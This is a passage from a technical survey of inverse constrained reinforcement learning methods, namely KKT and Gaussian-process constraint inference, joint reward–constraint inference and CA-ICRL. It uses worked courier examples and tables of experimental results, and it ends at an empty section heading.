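This collapse happens when training gives every network the same best answer for the unvisited region. Young shows that in linear models, when training doesn't determine the answer, the disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Ordinary demonstrations don't determine whether the yard is feasible. But if UAICRL's unfamiliar trajectories include the yard, the entropy reward gives every dropout pass the same target there, so the measured disagreement would probably collapse too.

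## Gaussian process posteriors over continuous constraints

BICRL requires a list of cells, and the neural posteriors of VICRL and UAICRL depend on the network's extrapolation in unvisited states. Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson, Necmiye Ozay and co-workers approached the problem from robotics, where states are continuous and engineers usually have equations for how the robot moves. They treat a demonstration as the solution to an optimisation problem and infer the constraint under which it would be one.

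### What a bend in the path reveals

Suppose the demonstrator chooses positions x₁, …, x_T to maximise a known nominal reward R, subject to an unknown rule g(x) ≤ 0 at every step. The forbidden region is where g is positive, and its boundary is where g is zero. If no small change to the trajectory would improve it, the trajectory is locally optimal and satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. At each step t there must be a number λ_t, called a multiplier, such that

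g(x_t) ≤ 0, λ_t ≥ 0 and λ_t g(x_t) = 0,

∇R = λ_t ∇g(x_t) + terms for the known constraints,

where ∇R is the direction in which moving x_t would raise the reward fastest. The multiplier measures how hard the unknown rule pushes back, and it can be positive only on the boundary.

Suppose a robot prefers short steps, with R equal to minus the sum of the squared step lengths, and moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 0.5) to (1, 0). Lowering the middle point would raise the reward at a rate of 2 per unit, so ∇R there is (0, −2). If no known constraint explains the bend, λ∇g must equal (0, −2). The boundary therefore passes through (0, 0.5), and the forbidden region lies directly below. The steepness of g is unknown, because a larger λ with a smaller slope would fit equally well.

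A real car may also bend its path because it cannot turn sharply. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, test for this by checking whether the conditions at each step can be satisfied with the known constraints alone. If they cannot, the point must lie on the unknown boundary. The test misses points where the path runs along a straight stretch of boundary, since the demonstrator would have gone straight there anyway. Chou and colleagues also discard boundary points where more than one slope direction fits.

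This evidence differs from the courier's choice of road. Switching from route A to shortcut B is a large change, so A can be locally optimal whether or not B is open, and three trips on A would leave the probability that B is open at its prior. But if the courier has to drive round the corner of the yard, a single trip shows where that corner is.

### A belief over boxes

The 2020 method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, describes the forbidden region as a union of boxes whose sides have unknown positions θ. It gives the demonstrations the same likelihood under every θ for which they are locally optimal, and a likelihood of zero under every other θ. The posterior is then

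p(θ | D) = p(θ) / (total prior probability of all consistent θ) if θ is consistent with D, and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm finds the consistent values by repeatedly extracting the largest remaining block of them. For unions of boxes, it provably finds the whole set in a finite number of rounds.

There is no β to choose, and seeing the same trip a hundred times has the same effect as seeing it once. The likelihood doesn't favour restrictive constraints either. The constraints that the demonstrations don't rule out therefore keep their relative probabilities from the prior.

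The paper shows this with a demonstration that reveals the left, right and bottom sides of an obstacle but not its top. A prior that favours large boxes led to more cautious plans than a uniform one. If the top could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres, a uniform prior would give a 20% chance that it is above 8 metres, while a prior proportional to the obstacle's height would give 36%. The paper's experiment comes closer than Scobee and Sastry's threshold test to showing how a prior affects undemonstrated states, although it compares only the planned trajectories.

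The main experiment used a simulated quadrotor drone carrying a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. After one demonstration, the planner chose the route most likely to be safe under the posterior, and replanned whenever it violated a constraint. It averaged 0.54 violations per task. A planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only states known to be forbidden averaged 9.10.

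Predicted and observed violations also agreed closely over 500,000 trials. The first plan was safe under 69% of the possible constraints, which, together with the figures for the backup plans, implies an average of about 0.53 violations. But the true constraints in these trials came from the posterior, so the test checks the arithmetic and not the prior. The reward experiments of Bajgar and colleagues had the same limitation.

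A prior that is too narrow can rule out the true constraints. In a test with a robot arm near a shelf, the model allowed for only one box, so its posterior gave zero probability to the true arrangement, and the arm hit a second object. After the collision, no single box could explain all the data, so the algorithm added another.

### From boxes to functions

Boxes are a poor description of a tree or a hillside. Chou and colleagues replaced them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. They used the squared-exponential kernel,

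k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the points, s is the prior standard deviation of g, and ℓ is the length scale. Points much closer than ℓ have nearly the same value, and points several length scales apart are almost independent.

Let K hold the kernel values between the observed points, k_z those between the observed points and a new point z, and y the observed values. With a prior mean of zero and noise variance σ², the posterior for g(z) has

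mean = k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance = s² − k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_z.

Each boundary point gives a value of zero and a slope. The same formulas apply to slopes because the slope of a Gaussian process is also Gaussian. The probability that z is forbidden is Φ(mean/standard deviation), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

### How soon the posterior returns to the prior

With one exact observation of the value at distance d, the variance is s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). This is 63% of the prior variance at one length scale and 98% at two. Adding the slope changes it to s²(1 − (1 + d²/ℓ²) exp(−d²/ℓ²)). The table assumes a slope of s/ℓ, a typical size under the prior, and moves straight away from the boundary point in either direction:

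| Distance in length scales | Variance, value only | Variance, value and slope | Chance forbidden, obstacle side | Chance forbidden, open side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 3% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 91% | 61% | 39% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 51% | 49% |

Far from the data, the posterior returns to the prior by construction, which VICRL's network does not guarantee. The length scale determines how quickly this happens with distance. If the yard lies 100 metres beyond a known boundary, on the obstacle side, its probability of being forbidden is 61% with a 50-metre length scale and 88% with a 100-metre one.

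Far from the data, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean. A prior mean of zero gives every state there a 50% chance of being forbidden, like a prior inclusion probability of 0.5. Setting the mean 1.28 prior standard deviations below zero lowers that chance to 10%.

Chou and colleagues fit the kernel's settings to the boundary points, with a penalty if the demonstrated states are not predicted to be safe by a comfortable margin. The fitted length scale therefore reflects obstacles near the demonstrations, but the method applies it to the whole map. The penalty affects only the kernel's settings and does not add observations, so the posterior can remain uncertain on a stretch of open road that the expert drove, far from any boundary point.

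The unknown steepness of g is also a problem because the method sets every boundary multiplier to 1. A sharper bend therefore produces a steeper slope, even though it is no better evidence of a boundary. Doubling the slope in the table would raise the 61% to about 71%.

### Accurate maps, pessimistic probabilities

The planner grows a tree of possible motions and keeps a branch only if the whole path from the start is safe with at least the required probability. It calculates that probability from the joint distribution of g along the path, which includes the correlations between states.

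Chou and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of states that it classified wrongly, first using the posterior mean and then a cautious rule that permits a state only if its chance of being forbidden is at most about 1%. The last column is for an earlier method that fits boxes:

| Task and number of demonstrations | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly forbidden, mean | Wrongly safe, cautious | Wrongly forbidden, cautious | Wrongly safe, boxes |
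|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup, 4 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0 | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Car on hills, 9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 66.3 | 5.9 |
| Quadrotor and two boxes, 24 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 87.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor and tree, 25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 37.8 | 14.9 |
| Three-joint arm, 50 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 73.5 | 17.2 |

The posterior mean was accurate, although the box method did better on the third task, where it was told in advance that there were two boxes. The Gaussian process left a hollow inside each box, as the first table suggests it would, because demonstrations provide no data there. A neural network trained on the same points and slopes wrongly classified between 11% and 53% of states as safe.

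The cautious rule removed nearly all the dangerous errors, but in three tasks it also marked most of the map as off-limits. Chou and colleagues argue that this can be desirable because it keeps plans near the data and away from constraints that no demonstration touched. They also list it as a limitation because it may restrict the robot needlessly.

The paper doesn't report calibration, but its error rates allow a rough check. One set of error rates is for a rule that permits a state only if the posterior mean is at least one standard deviation below zero, which means at most a 16% chance of being forbidden. Comparing this rule with one that uses the posterior mean alone isolates the states with a 16% to 50% chance of being forbidden under the model. If the percentages are shares of all states, about 58.3% of the car's map was in this band and in fact permitted, and 1.4% was in fact forbidden,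 so only 2.4% of the states in the band were forbidden. Across the five tasks, this figure ranges from 0.3% to 4.9%.

So the probabilities were much too high on these maps. There were only five maps, and neighbouring states tend to be permitted or forbidden together, so the states provide less evidence than the same number of independent states would. Still, the model's safety guarantee assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and these maps had far more open space than such draws usually have.

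The planned trajectories are less informative. The paper shows eleven plans for the car and the tree, each required to be safe with at least 90% probability, and none broke the true constraint. If each plan had exactly a 90% chance of being safe, independently of the others, all eleven would still be safe 31% of the time.

### Drawing whole constraints from the posterior

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) keeps the same Gaussian process and also draws complete constraint functions from it. Each draw adds a random combination of 1,000 waves to the posterior mean, corrected so that the draw stays consistent with the boundary data. Like BICRL's samples, the draws show which states tend to be forbidden together.

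The researchers multiply the random part of each draw by a factor, usually 0.3. Under the standard scaling, a factor of 1 would give ordinary posterior draws, so theirs have 9% of the posterior variance. A state with a 16% chance of being forbidden would be forbidden in about 1 draw in 2,300. The algorithm uses the draws to propose places to ask about, and the reduced variance is acceptable for that, but a planner should not estimate risk by counting draws.

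The learned constraint classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly in three tasks with a simple wheeled robot when the algorithm chose the demonstrations, and 94.9% to 99.1% when they were chosen at random. For a quadrotor, accuracy was 99.2% with the algorithm's choices and 94.2% with random ones. These results show that a few well-placed demonstrations can locate a boundary accurately, but the paper doesn't test whether the stated probabilities are calibrated.

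### Neural networks without unsafe data

Zhang and colleagues returned to neural networks in autumn 2026 with CF-KKT, a method that combines the KKT conditions with synthetic violations. The KKT part of the training penalises a constraint that fails to explain the expert's actions and discourages the network from placing every demonstrated state far inside the safe region. The synthetic violations are 24-step variations on the expert's actions, and training raises g along them.

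The experiments tested each part separately on five simulated robot tasks, measuring how often a forbidden state scored higher than a permitted one, where guessing gives 50%. With the KKT conditions alone, the network scored between 38% and 52% on four tasks and 98% on HalfCheetah. So in most tasks, optimality on the expert's path gave the network almost no information about states elsewhere.

With synthetic violations alone, the average rose to 78%, but the network rejected every state in the test data. With both, the average was 75%, and the share of states the network permitted was on average within 12 percentage points of the true share. The network does not output probabilities, so when Zhang and colleagues call this better calibration, they mean that the cutoff is better placed.

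In each task, at least 92% of the synthetic violations broke the true constraint somewhere. CF-KKT's agents took 35% to 97% fewer violating steps than those of an offline method that learned from additional data containing violations. They still violated the constraint on about 54 of 1,000 steps in HalfCheetah and 74 in a walking task.

In a separate maze experiment, CF-KKT recovered the shape of the forbidden regions better than its rivals. However, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method. This in effect assumes how common forbidden states are, so the comparison tests where a method places them, not how many it would find.

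### What the robotics methods assume

Like most reinforcement learning methods for this problem, the KKT methods assume the nominal reward is known, though the 2020 method can also learn unknown parameters of the reward. The KKT methods make stronger assumptions about the robot and its demonstrator, but they need few demonstrations and no exploration that might violate the constraints.

The two Bayesian methods assume known, deterministic dynamics. If wind pushes a drone sideways and the dynamics model omits wind, the method may wrongly infer a constraint boundary from the bend in the drone's path. CF-KKT instead learns the dynamics from the demonstrations, but errors in the learned model can distort the inferred constraint.

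KKT-based methods also need demonstrations that are very close to locally optimal. Under the maximum-entropy model, a small wobble counts as a random mistake, but under the exact KKT test it would count as evidence of an obstacle. The 2020 method replaces the exact conditions with penalties for violating them, and it worked with imperfect human demonstrations on the robot arm. In an example of the possible error from Zhang and colleagues, the true boundary was at −3. The estimate from a single trajectory was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for an Ant robot whose demonstrations satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

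The Gaussian process adds the assumption that the constraint is smooth. In the two-box task, the sharp corners produced ripples in the learned function. A fence much thinner than the length scale would also be hard to represent.

Covering the space is also harder in higher dimensions. If the space is ten length scales wide in each direction, placing one boundary point per length scale takes 100 points in two dimensions and ten million for an arm with seven joints. Demonstrations provide these points only where the expert pressed against a constraint, so most of the arm's possible positions will keep a probability close to the prior.

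## Joint inference of unknown rewards and unknown constraints

Most of the methods so far assume the nominal reward is known. If the reward is also unknown, a demonstrator who stays off a road may be obeying a rule or may dislike the road.

Suppose a courier can take route A, with weight 1, or route B, with weight 2, and takes A three times. If B is open and the courier doesn't mind it, the probability of these three trips is 1/27. If B is forbidden, the probability is 1. If B is open but runs past a tannery that the courier dislikes as much as losing 5 units of reward, B's weight falls to 2e^(−5), or about 0.013, and the probability is 1/1.013³, or about 0.96. The three trips are therefore only 1.04 times as likely if B is forbidden as they are if B is disliked.

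If each of these two explanations has a prior probability of 10%, the posterior is 44% for forbidden, 43% for disliked and 13% for open and not disliked. An observer who assumed the courier had no dislikes would put the probability of a ban at 75%.

Observing more trips distinguishes a ban from a large penalty only slowly. It takes 172 trips on A to favour a ban over a penalty of 5 by ten to one, and about 25,000 to favour it over a penalty of 10 by the same ratio. If a ban carries a finite penalty, as in BICRL, a dislike of the same size has exactly the same likelihood, so no number of trips can distinguish the two.

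The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a delivery beyond B now adds a bonus of 6 to any trip through B. B's weight becomes 2e^(6−5), or 5.4, so a courier who dislikes the smell takes B on 84% of trips, while a courier who obeys a ban never does. An agent that learned the wrong explanation will either break a rule or give up the bonus unnecessarily.

### Segments with their own goals and constraints

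One way to infer rewards and constraints together is to allow only very simple rewards. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) does this for robot arms. Its method, CBN-IRL, splits a single demonstration into segments, each with a subgoal and local constraints. For example, an arm carries a clamp to the mouth of a pipe and then slides it along the pipe, and the clamp has to stay centred only in the second segment.

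The reward in a segment is 1 at the subgoal, which must be one of the demonstrated states, and 0 everywhere else. The constraints apply to features, such as the clamp's distance from the pipe's centreline. A state s satisfies the constraint on feature k if

|f_k(s) − f̂_k| ≤ ζ,

where f̂_k is the feature's average value in the segment and ζ is a tolerance that the researchers chose by experiment. While a constraint is active, any move that would break it has probability zero.

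"Nonparametric" means the number of segments is not fixed in advance. With n observations, the prior probability that an observation joins a segment containing m others is m/(n − 1 + η), and that it starts a new one is η/(n − 1 + η). For 100 observations, the chance of a new segment is 9% if η is 10 and about 1 in 99,000 if η is 0.001. The likelihood of an action is the same as in Bayesian reward inference, with Q* calculated for the segment's subgoal and constraints.

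CBN-IRL explores the posterior with blocked Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others. Each round has two steps:

1. Assign every observation to a segment, with probability proportional to the prior above times the likelihood of the observed action in that segment.
2. For each segment, draw a subgoal and a set of constraints together, given the observations now assigned to it.

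Considering every combination of constraints would make the second step slow. CBN-IRL drops any feature that never holds steady during the demonstration, then considers only two options, constraining all the remaining features or none of them. With five features, that reduces 32 combinations to two.

The published formula for this step adds the likelihoods of a segment's observations, although Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent observations. If one explanation gives each of ten actions a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.3, multiplying favours the first by 59,049 to 1, but adding favours it by only 3 to 1. The sample frequencies from a literal implementation would therefore not be posterior probabilities. Park and colleagues use only the most frequent sample, which is less sensitive to the error.

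In simulation, the learning methods saw one demonstration on a straight pipe. The table gives the number of successes from 100 random starting poses on each of four pipes:

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy reward inference | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals without constraints (3 or 17) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
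| CBN-IRL, 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| CBN-IRL, 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

Subgoals along a straight pipe are of little use on a bent one, but the constraint "stay centred on the pipe" applies to both. A real robot arm also moved a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard hole.

These are strong results for a single demonstration, but the method resolves the ambiguity between rewards and constraints by assumption. A reward that is zero everywhere except at the subgoal can't represent a dislike, so the courier's aversion to the tannery could only appear as a constraint. The method can mistake a habit for a constraint in the same way. If the demonstrator happened to hold the clamp at a constant height, height becomes a candidate constraint, and the all-or-none choice means that accepting the real centring constraint also means accepting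 the accidental one.

The result is usually cautious about undemonstrated states, since an active constraint forbids every state whose features are too far from the demonstrated average. But the experiments counted completed tasks and did not check any probabilities.

### Penalties turned into probabilities

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the learned penalties described earlier. The method takes the nominal reward as given, and each update raises the penalty on features that the model visits more often than the demonstrators do. It does not distinguish a ban from a strong dislike. In the test grids, violating a constraint carried a penalty of 50, compared with a penalty of 4 for an ordinary step and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

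The S-shaped curve that turns each penalty into a probability has the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)).

Here σ is the pooled standard deviation of the rewards in the nominal world and the learned one. The formula treats the penalty needed to count as a constraint as a random quantity with a logistic distribution. This distribution describes uncertainty about the definition of "constraint" and is not a posterior. A penalty of 5 has a 73% probability of counting as a constraint if σ is 2.5, 50% if σ is 5 and 38% if σ is 10.

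On Scobee and Sastry's grid, Glazier and colleagues treated transitions as forbidden if their estimated probability of being constrained was at least 0.6. This produced fewer false constraints than the 2019 method when demonstrations were scarce, and about as many when they were plentiful. On random grids where 10% of actions failed, errors fell as demonstrations accumulated. However, the "true" probabilities in that test came from applying the same formula to the true penalties, so the smaller errors show only that the penalty estimates improved. The test did not check whether the probabilities were calibrated.

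### How much one task can settle

Even if we know the constraint exactly and only the reward is unknown, unlimited demonstrations may not identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows this with a choice between two actions. The first action earns 0 and the second earns 2, so without the constraint a maximum-entropy demonstrator would take the second 88% of the time. The constraint limits the second action to 75%, so the demonstrator takes it exactly 75% of the time.

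An observer who ignores the rule infers that the second action is worth log 3, or 1.10, more than the first. An observer who knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, because the rule would hold the demonstrator to 75% at any larger value. Without the rule, the demonstrator would choose the second action 75% of the time if the difference were 1.10, 88% if it were 2, and 99% if it were 5.

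Their general theorem describes every reward that explains a given behaviour. Under the maximum-entropy model, we can start from one such reward and change it in two ways without changing the behaviour. The first is potential shaping, which in effect adds a bonus for arriving at a state and subtracts it on leaving. The second is to add any positive multiple of a constraint's cost to the reward, provided that the demonstrator is exactly at that constraint's limit. If the demonstrator is below the limit, the constraint adds no ambiguity.

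Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward transfers to all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. With more than one state and no restriction on the reward, demonstrations from one environment are never enough to recover the reward this precisely. They can be enough if the reward is restricted to combinations of a few features, and no such combination reproduces potential shaping or a constraint cost. These results assume that the constraints are known. When they are unknown, each candidate constraint has its own set of matching rewards, so the ambiguity can only grow.

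*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that jointly learns a task reward and a residual constraint that sum to the total reward. Within a single task, only the total affects the likelihood. The courier's predicted trips are the same whether the penalty of 5 is in the task reward or the constraint, so the split has to come from an extra assumption or from other tasks.

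### Evidence from other tasks and other people

Demonstrations provide much better evidence when the demonstrator has a good reason to break a rule. If the courier takes A once while the bonus of 6 is on offer, that trip favours a ban over a dislike of 5 by a factor of 6.4, which is as much evidence as 139 ordinary trips would provide.

Demonstrations from people with different preferences can help separate rewards from constraints, because a state that one person dislikes may suit another. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates which type of expert produced each trajectory, fits a reward to each type, and searches for forbidden states that all types share. With two types on a small grid, about 87% of the states it marked as forbidden were in fact forbidden, and it found 95.5% of the forbidden states.

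Its answers for individual states can still depend on whether rewards or constraints are fitted first. In its example with two experts, it gave water a negative reward for both and also marked it as forbidden, though either would explain why nobody stepped there. For the courier, suppose the reward step has already given B a penalty of 5. Banning B then raises the log-likelihood by only 0.013 per trip, below the threshold of 0.05 from the two-type test, so the search leaves B open. If the constraint step came first, the gain would be 1.10 and the search would ban B.

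In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer constraints without estimating rewards. Their method, mentioned earlier, permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviours. They record each demonstration's average for features such as time spent close to another car, and assume that the unknown costs are weighted sums of these features. If two policies both keep their average costs under the limits, so does any mixture of them. The demonstrations must be safe but need not be optimal for any reward.

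They prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For every policy outside it, some combination of rewards and constraints fits the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. On a map where each cell is its own feature, the set excludes any policy that enters the yard, because no demonstration goes there. The method doesn't estimate the probability that the yard is forbidden, so it avoids the yard whether that probability is 1% or 99%.

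They also show why reward inference can fail here. If the demonstrator in the two-action example makes no random mistakes and there is no rule, mixing the actions is optimal only when both are worth the same. But then always taking the second action is also optimal, and that breaks the 75% limit. There may also be no single penalty that works across tasks. If the second action is worth 2 more than the first in one task and 3 more in another, the same limit produces the same 75% in both, but the penalty that explains it must be exactly 2 in the first task and 3 in the second.

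In 10-by-10 gridworlds, their method consistently returned safe policies, but three versions of reward inference did not, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. In a driving simulator, the researchers learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then applied them to a car that had to go straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, the car drove safely and earned high reward. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no permitted policy and defaulted to keeping the car still before the junction. Cars trained by reward inference usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and safe-distance rules, and did so far more often when they reused a learned penalty for a new task.

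### Ordinary reward inference as a substitute

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue that constraints need no special treatment during learning. The usual method learns a cost c and adjusts a multiplier λ so that the policy maximises the reward minus λc while staying within the cost limit. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, a network can learn λc directly, without a separate multiplier. The problem then becomes ordinary reward inference with a known reward and a learned penalty. The network's output can't be a feasibility between 0 and 1, because that would cap the penalty.

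They tested this on the five robot tasks from the VICRL benchmark but did not compare it with VICRL itself. Over five training runs, their full version earned significantly more reward before any violation than the maximum-entropy loop on all four summary measures, and had significantly fewer violations on all but one. Most of the gain in reward over their basic version came from discouraging large costs on the expert's trajectories instead of cutting the costs off at fixed bounds. They also trained their policies with a different algorithm from the benchmark's, so they don't claim that reward inference is better in every case.

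*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Yue, Wang and colleagues, is partly a reply. They confirm that learning a correction to the reward takes fewer samples than learning a separate cost, for which their upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other constants. This factor is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But they also prove that new rewards or new dynamics can outweigh a correction, just as the bonus outweighed the courier's penalty.

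Their experiments used four gridworlds. The goal's reward was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 or 15 in the new environments, where random actions were also twice as common. Agents with the transferred correction entered forbidden squares, while agents with the transferred cost function learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as the expert. Multiplying the goal's reward by up to 15 is a harsh but fair test of a fixed penalty, because the original task doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

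The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues would take the learned cost out of the reward and impose it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier instead of the old penalty, so they see no loss in transfer. In the courier example, a bonus of 6 outweighs a fixed penalty of 5, but a constraint that the cost of B must stay at zero still holds. The argument seems right for hard constraints, although their reported robot tests don't check it because they stay within the original tasks.

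Two practical problems remain. A correction to the reward can be a bonus for the expert's route instead of a penalty on the rival route, and a bonus can't serve as a constraint, which is one reason the learned costs are pushed to be positive. Someone also has to choose the new limit, and a limit of zero forbids every state to which an imperfect fit assigns a small positive cost.

Converting a penalty into a constraint also assumes that the courier avoided the road because of a ban rather than dislike, although the three trips favoured a ban by a factor of only 1.04. If the courier only disliked the smell, the new rule closes a usable road. Safety may justify that risk, but the engineer would be choosing to treat the road as banned without the data having established it.

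Explicit constraints also have limits. Yue and colleagues find that a learned cost does not guarantee safety when the constraint is soft, though it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a reward correction is. Qadri and colleagues showed that the learned constraint set depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle moves, so even a hard constraint may not suit a different vehicle.

For hard constraints, the guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more than the expert's choice in the original task and would also do so in the new one. This includes shortcut B if it is still a shortcut, but not the yard, because driving there never offered the courier extra reward. In this theory, a cost function that fits the demonstrations gives actions like this no extra cost, so an agent with a new delivery beyond the yard would drive through it.

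## Asking for a constraint at a chosen confidence level (CA-ICRL)

An engineer who doesn't want an agent to cross places like the yard by default might prefer to decide in advance how much risk of breaking a rule to accept. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and four co-authors, introduces a method for this called CA-ICRL. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and CA-ICRL is supposed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with at least that probability.

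On a motorway, a 90% confidence level should produce a required gap between cars that is at least as long as the true minimum safe gap 90% of the time. (The paper's impact statement has this inequality the wrong way round, which would usually make the gap too short.)

### Counting resemblances to the demonstrations

CA-ICRL keeps the usual loop of training a policy and updating the constraint. Like VICRL, it describes feasibility with a Beta distribution, but it does so for a whole trajectory instead of for each step. Subramanian and colleagues interpret the feasibility φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge trajectory τ safe, and the Beta distribution as the uncertainty about that fraction due to limited data.

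A transformer network compares τ with each of the N expert trajectories in turn. For expert trajectory i, it outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, fᵢ and uᵢ, which act as fractional votes that τ is feasible or infeasible. If each parameter of the Beta starts at 1, the totals are

α₁ = 1 + f₁ + … + f_N and α₂ = 1 + u₁ + … + u_N.

CA-ICRL then uses a quantile of this distribution as the feasibility. If ξ is the confidence level and F is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(α₁, α₂),

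φ*(τ) = F⁻¹(1 − ξ).

If the Beta distribution is correct, the true fraction is at least φ*(τ) with probability ξ. The inverse has no closed form, so the code approximates it with a lookup table in steps of 0.001.

Suppose each comparison adds 0.08 to the feasible count and 0.02 to the infeasible count. The feasibilities are then:

| Demonstrations | Distribution | 50% confidence | 70% confidence | 90% confidence |
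|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 100 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.764 | 0.695 | 0.585 |
| 300 | Beta(25, 7) | 0.787 | 0.747 | 0.685 |

A higher confidence level lowers the feasibility and so makes the constraint stricter. More demonstrations narrow the Beta distribution and raise its low quantiles, which loosens the constraint. Its mean would have risen only from 0.75 to 0.78 between 100 and 300 demonstrations, and would have been the same at every confidence level.

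The policy step should then put an upper limit on the expected cost, 1 − φ*. The published algorithm puts that limit on φ* instead, which must be a mistake, because it would force the agent to choose infeasible trajectories.

### Whether more demonstrations should loosen a constraint

Loosening the constraint makes sense for trajectories that resemble the demonstrations. The shortest gap we have seen may be 30 metres after watching 20 drivers and 21 metres after watching 2,000. But in the courier example, an exact posterior gives the opposite result.

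With a prior inclusion probability of 0.1, after three trips on A, we can calculate the probability that a given list of closures includes every road or yard that is really forbidden:

| Closures | Chance of covering the true constraint |
|---|---|
| none | 21% |
| B | 81% |
| B and D | 90% |
| B, D and E | 100% |

An engineer who asks for 80% confidence would therefore close only B, and one who asks for 95% would close all three. Each trip the courier makes on A makes the detour D slightly more likely to be forbidden. By the twelfth trip, closing B alone no longer gives 80% coverage, so the engineer must also close D. More trips on A would never reopen the yard at 95% confidence. The constraint loosens only if the courier drives somewhere new.

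CA-ICRL could treat the yard quite differently. If the network assigns no resemblance between a trip through the yard and the demonstrations, both counts stay at zero and the feasibility is 1 − ξ, so the confidence level acts as a prior. But training does not force the counts to zero for unfamiliar trajectories. If every comparison adds 0.08 and 0.02 to the counts, as in the earlier example, the yard's feasibility at 90% confidence rises from 0.100 to 0.685 after 300 trips that never went near it.

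The Beta parameters grow with the number of demonstrations, which Liu and colleagues describe as a reduction in epistemic uncertainty. This is true only when the added demonstrations are relevant to the trajectory in question, and the network has to learn which ones are relevant.

### The seven tasks

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the VICRL benchmark's five robot tasks, with random noise in the motion, and on its two highway tasks. They compared it with VICRL, the maximum-entropy loop, the adversarial method and the classifier. They repeated every experiment 50 times, far more than the three to five random seeds common in this literature.

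At a confidence level of 70%, CA-ICRL's constraint violation rate fell below 30% in every robot task except the Biased Pendulum, where all the methods struggled but CA-ICRL had fewer violations than its rivals. On the highway, it had fewer violations and higher reward than they did. When the researchers tested the trained policies, 50 of the 56 comparisons with rival methods were statistically significant, and five of the six exceptions were in the Pendulum task.

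They attribute this to caution early in training. The rival methods start with a poor constraint, so the policy learns aggressive behaviour that later has to be corrected. CA-ICRL starts out strict and needs fewer corrections. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, CA-ICRL would be useful even if its confidence levels were meaningless.

One experiment ran CA-ICRL on Blocked Walker with 150 demonstrations at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both violations and reward fell as the level rose. Users can therefore adjust how cautious the policy is by changing the confidence level, which the earlier methods did not allow.

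The researchers go further and conclude that the constraints were at least as conservative as the true ones with the stated confidence at all four levels. Blocked Walker is a weak test of this claim. By their standard, a confidence level of 30% allows violations in up to 70% of trajectories. In the original VICRL benchmark, the four methods had no confidence setting, yet each violated the constraint in at most 19% of Walker trajectories, so all four would have passed at 30%, 50% and 70%. The CA-ICRL experiments may have been harder, though, because of the added noise.

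Another test used 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence. On Walker, violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and reward increased with the number of demonstrations. CA-ICRL had fewer violations and more reward than VICRL throughout. Results were similar on most of the other robots, but violations on the Pendulum stayed high. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 300 to as many as 20,000 improved performance only slightly.

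The CA-ICRL paper attributes the increase in reward to a looser constraint. That may be right, but more data could also raise reward by helping a method find the correct boundary or learn a better policy. Measuring the constraint directly would have shown whether it had loosened.

CA-ICRL is slow because it compares every trajectory from the policy with every demonstration, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average on a machine with two A100 GPUs.

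### A low violation rate is not coverage

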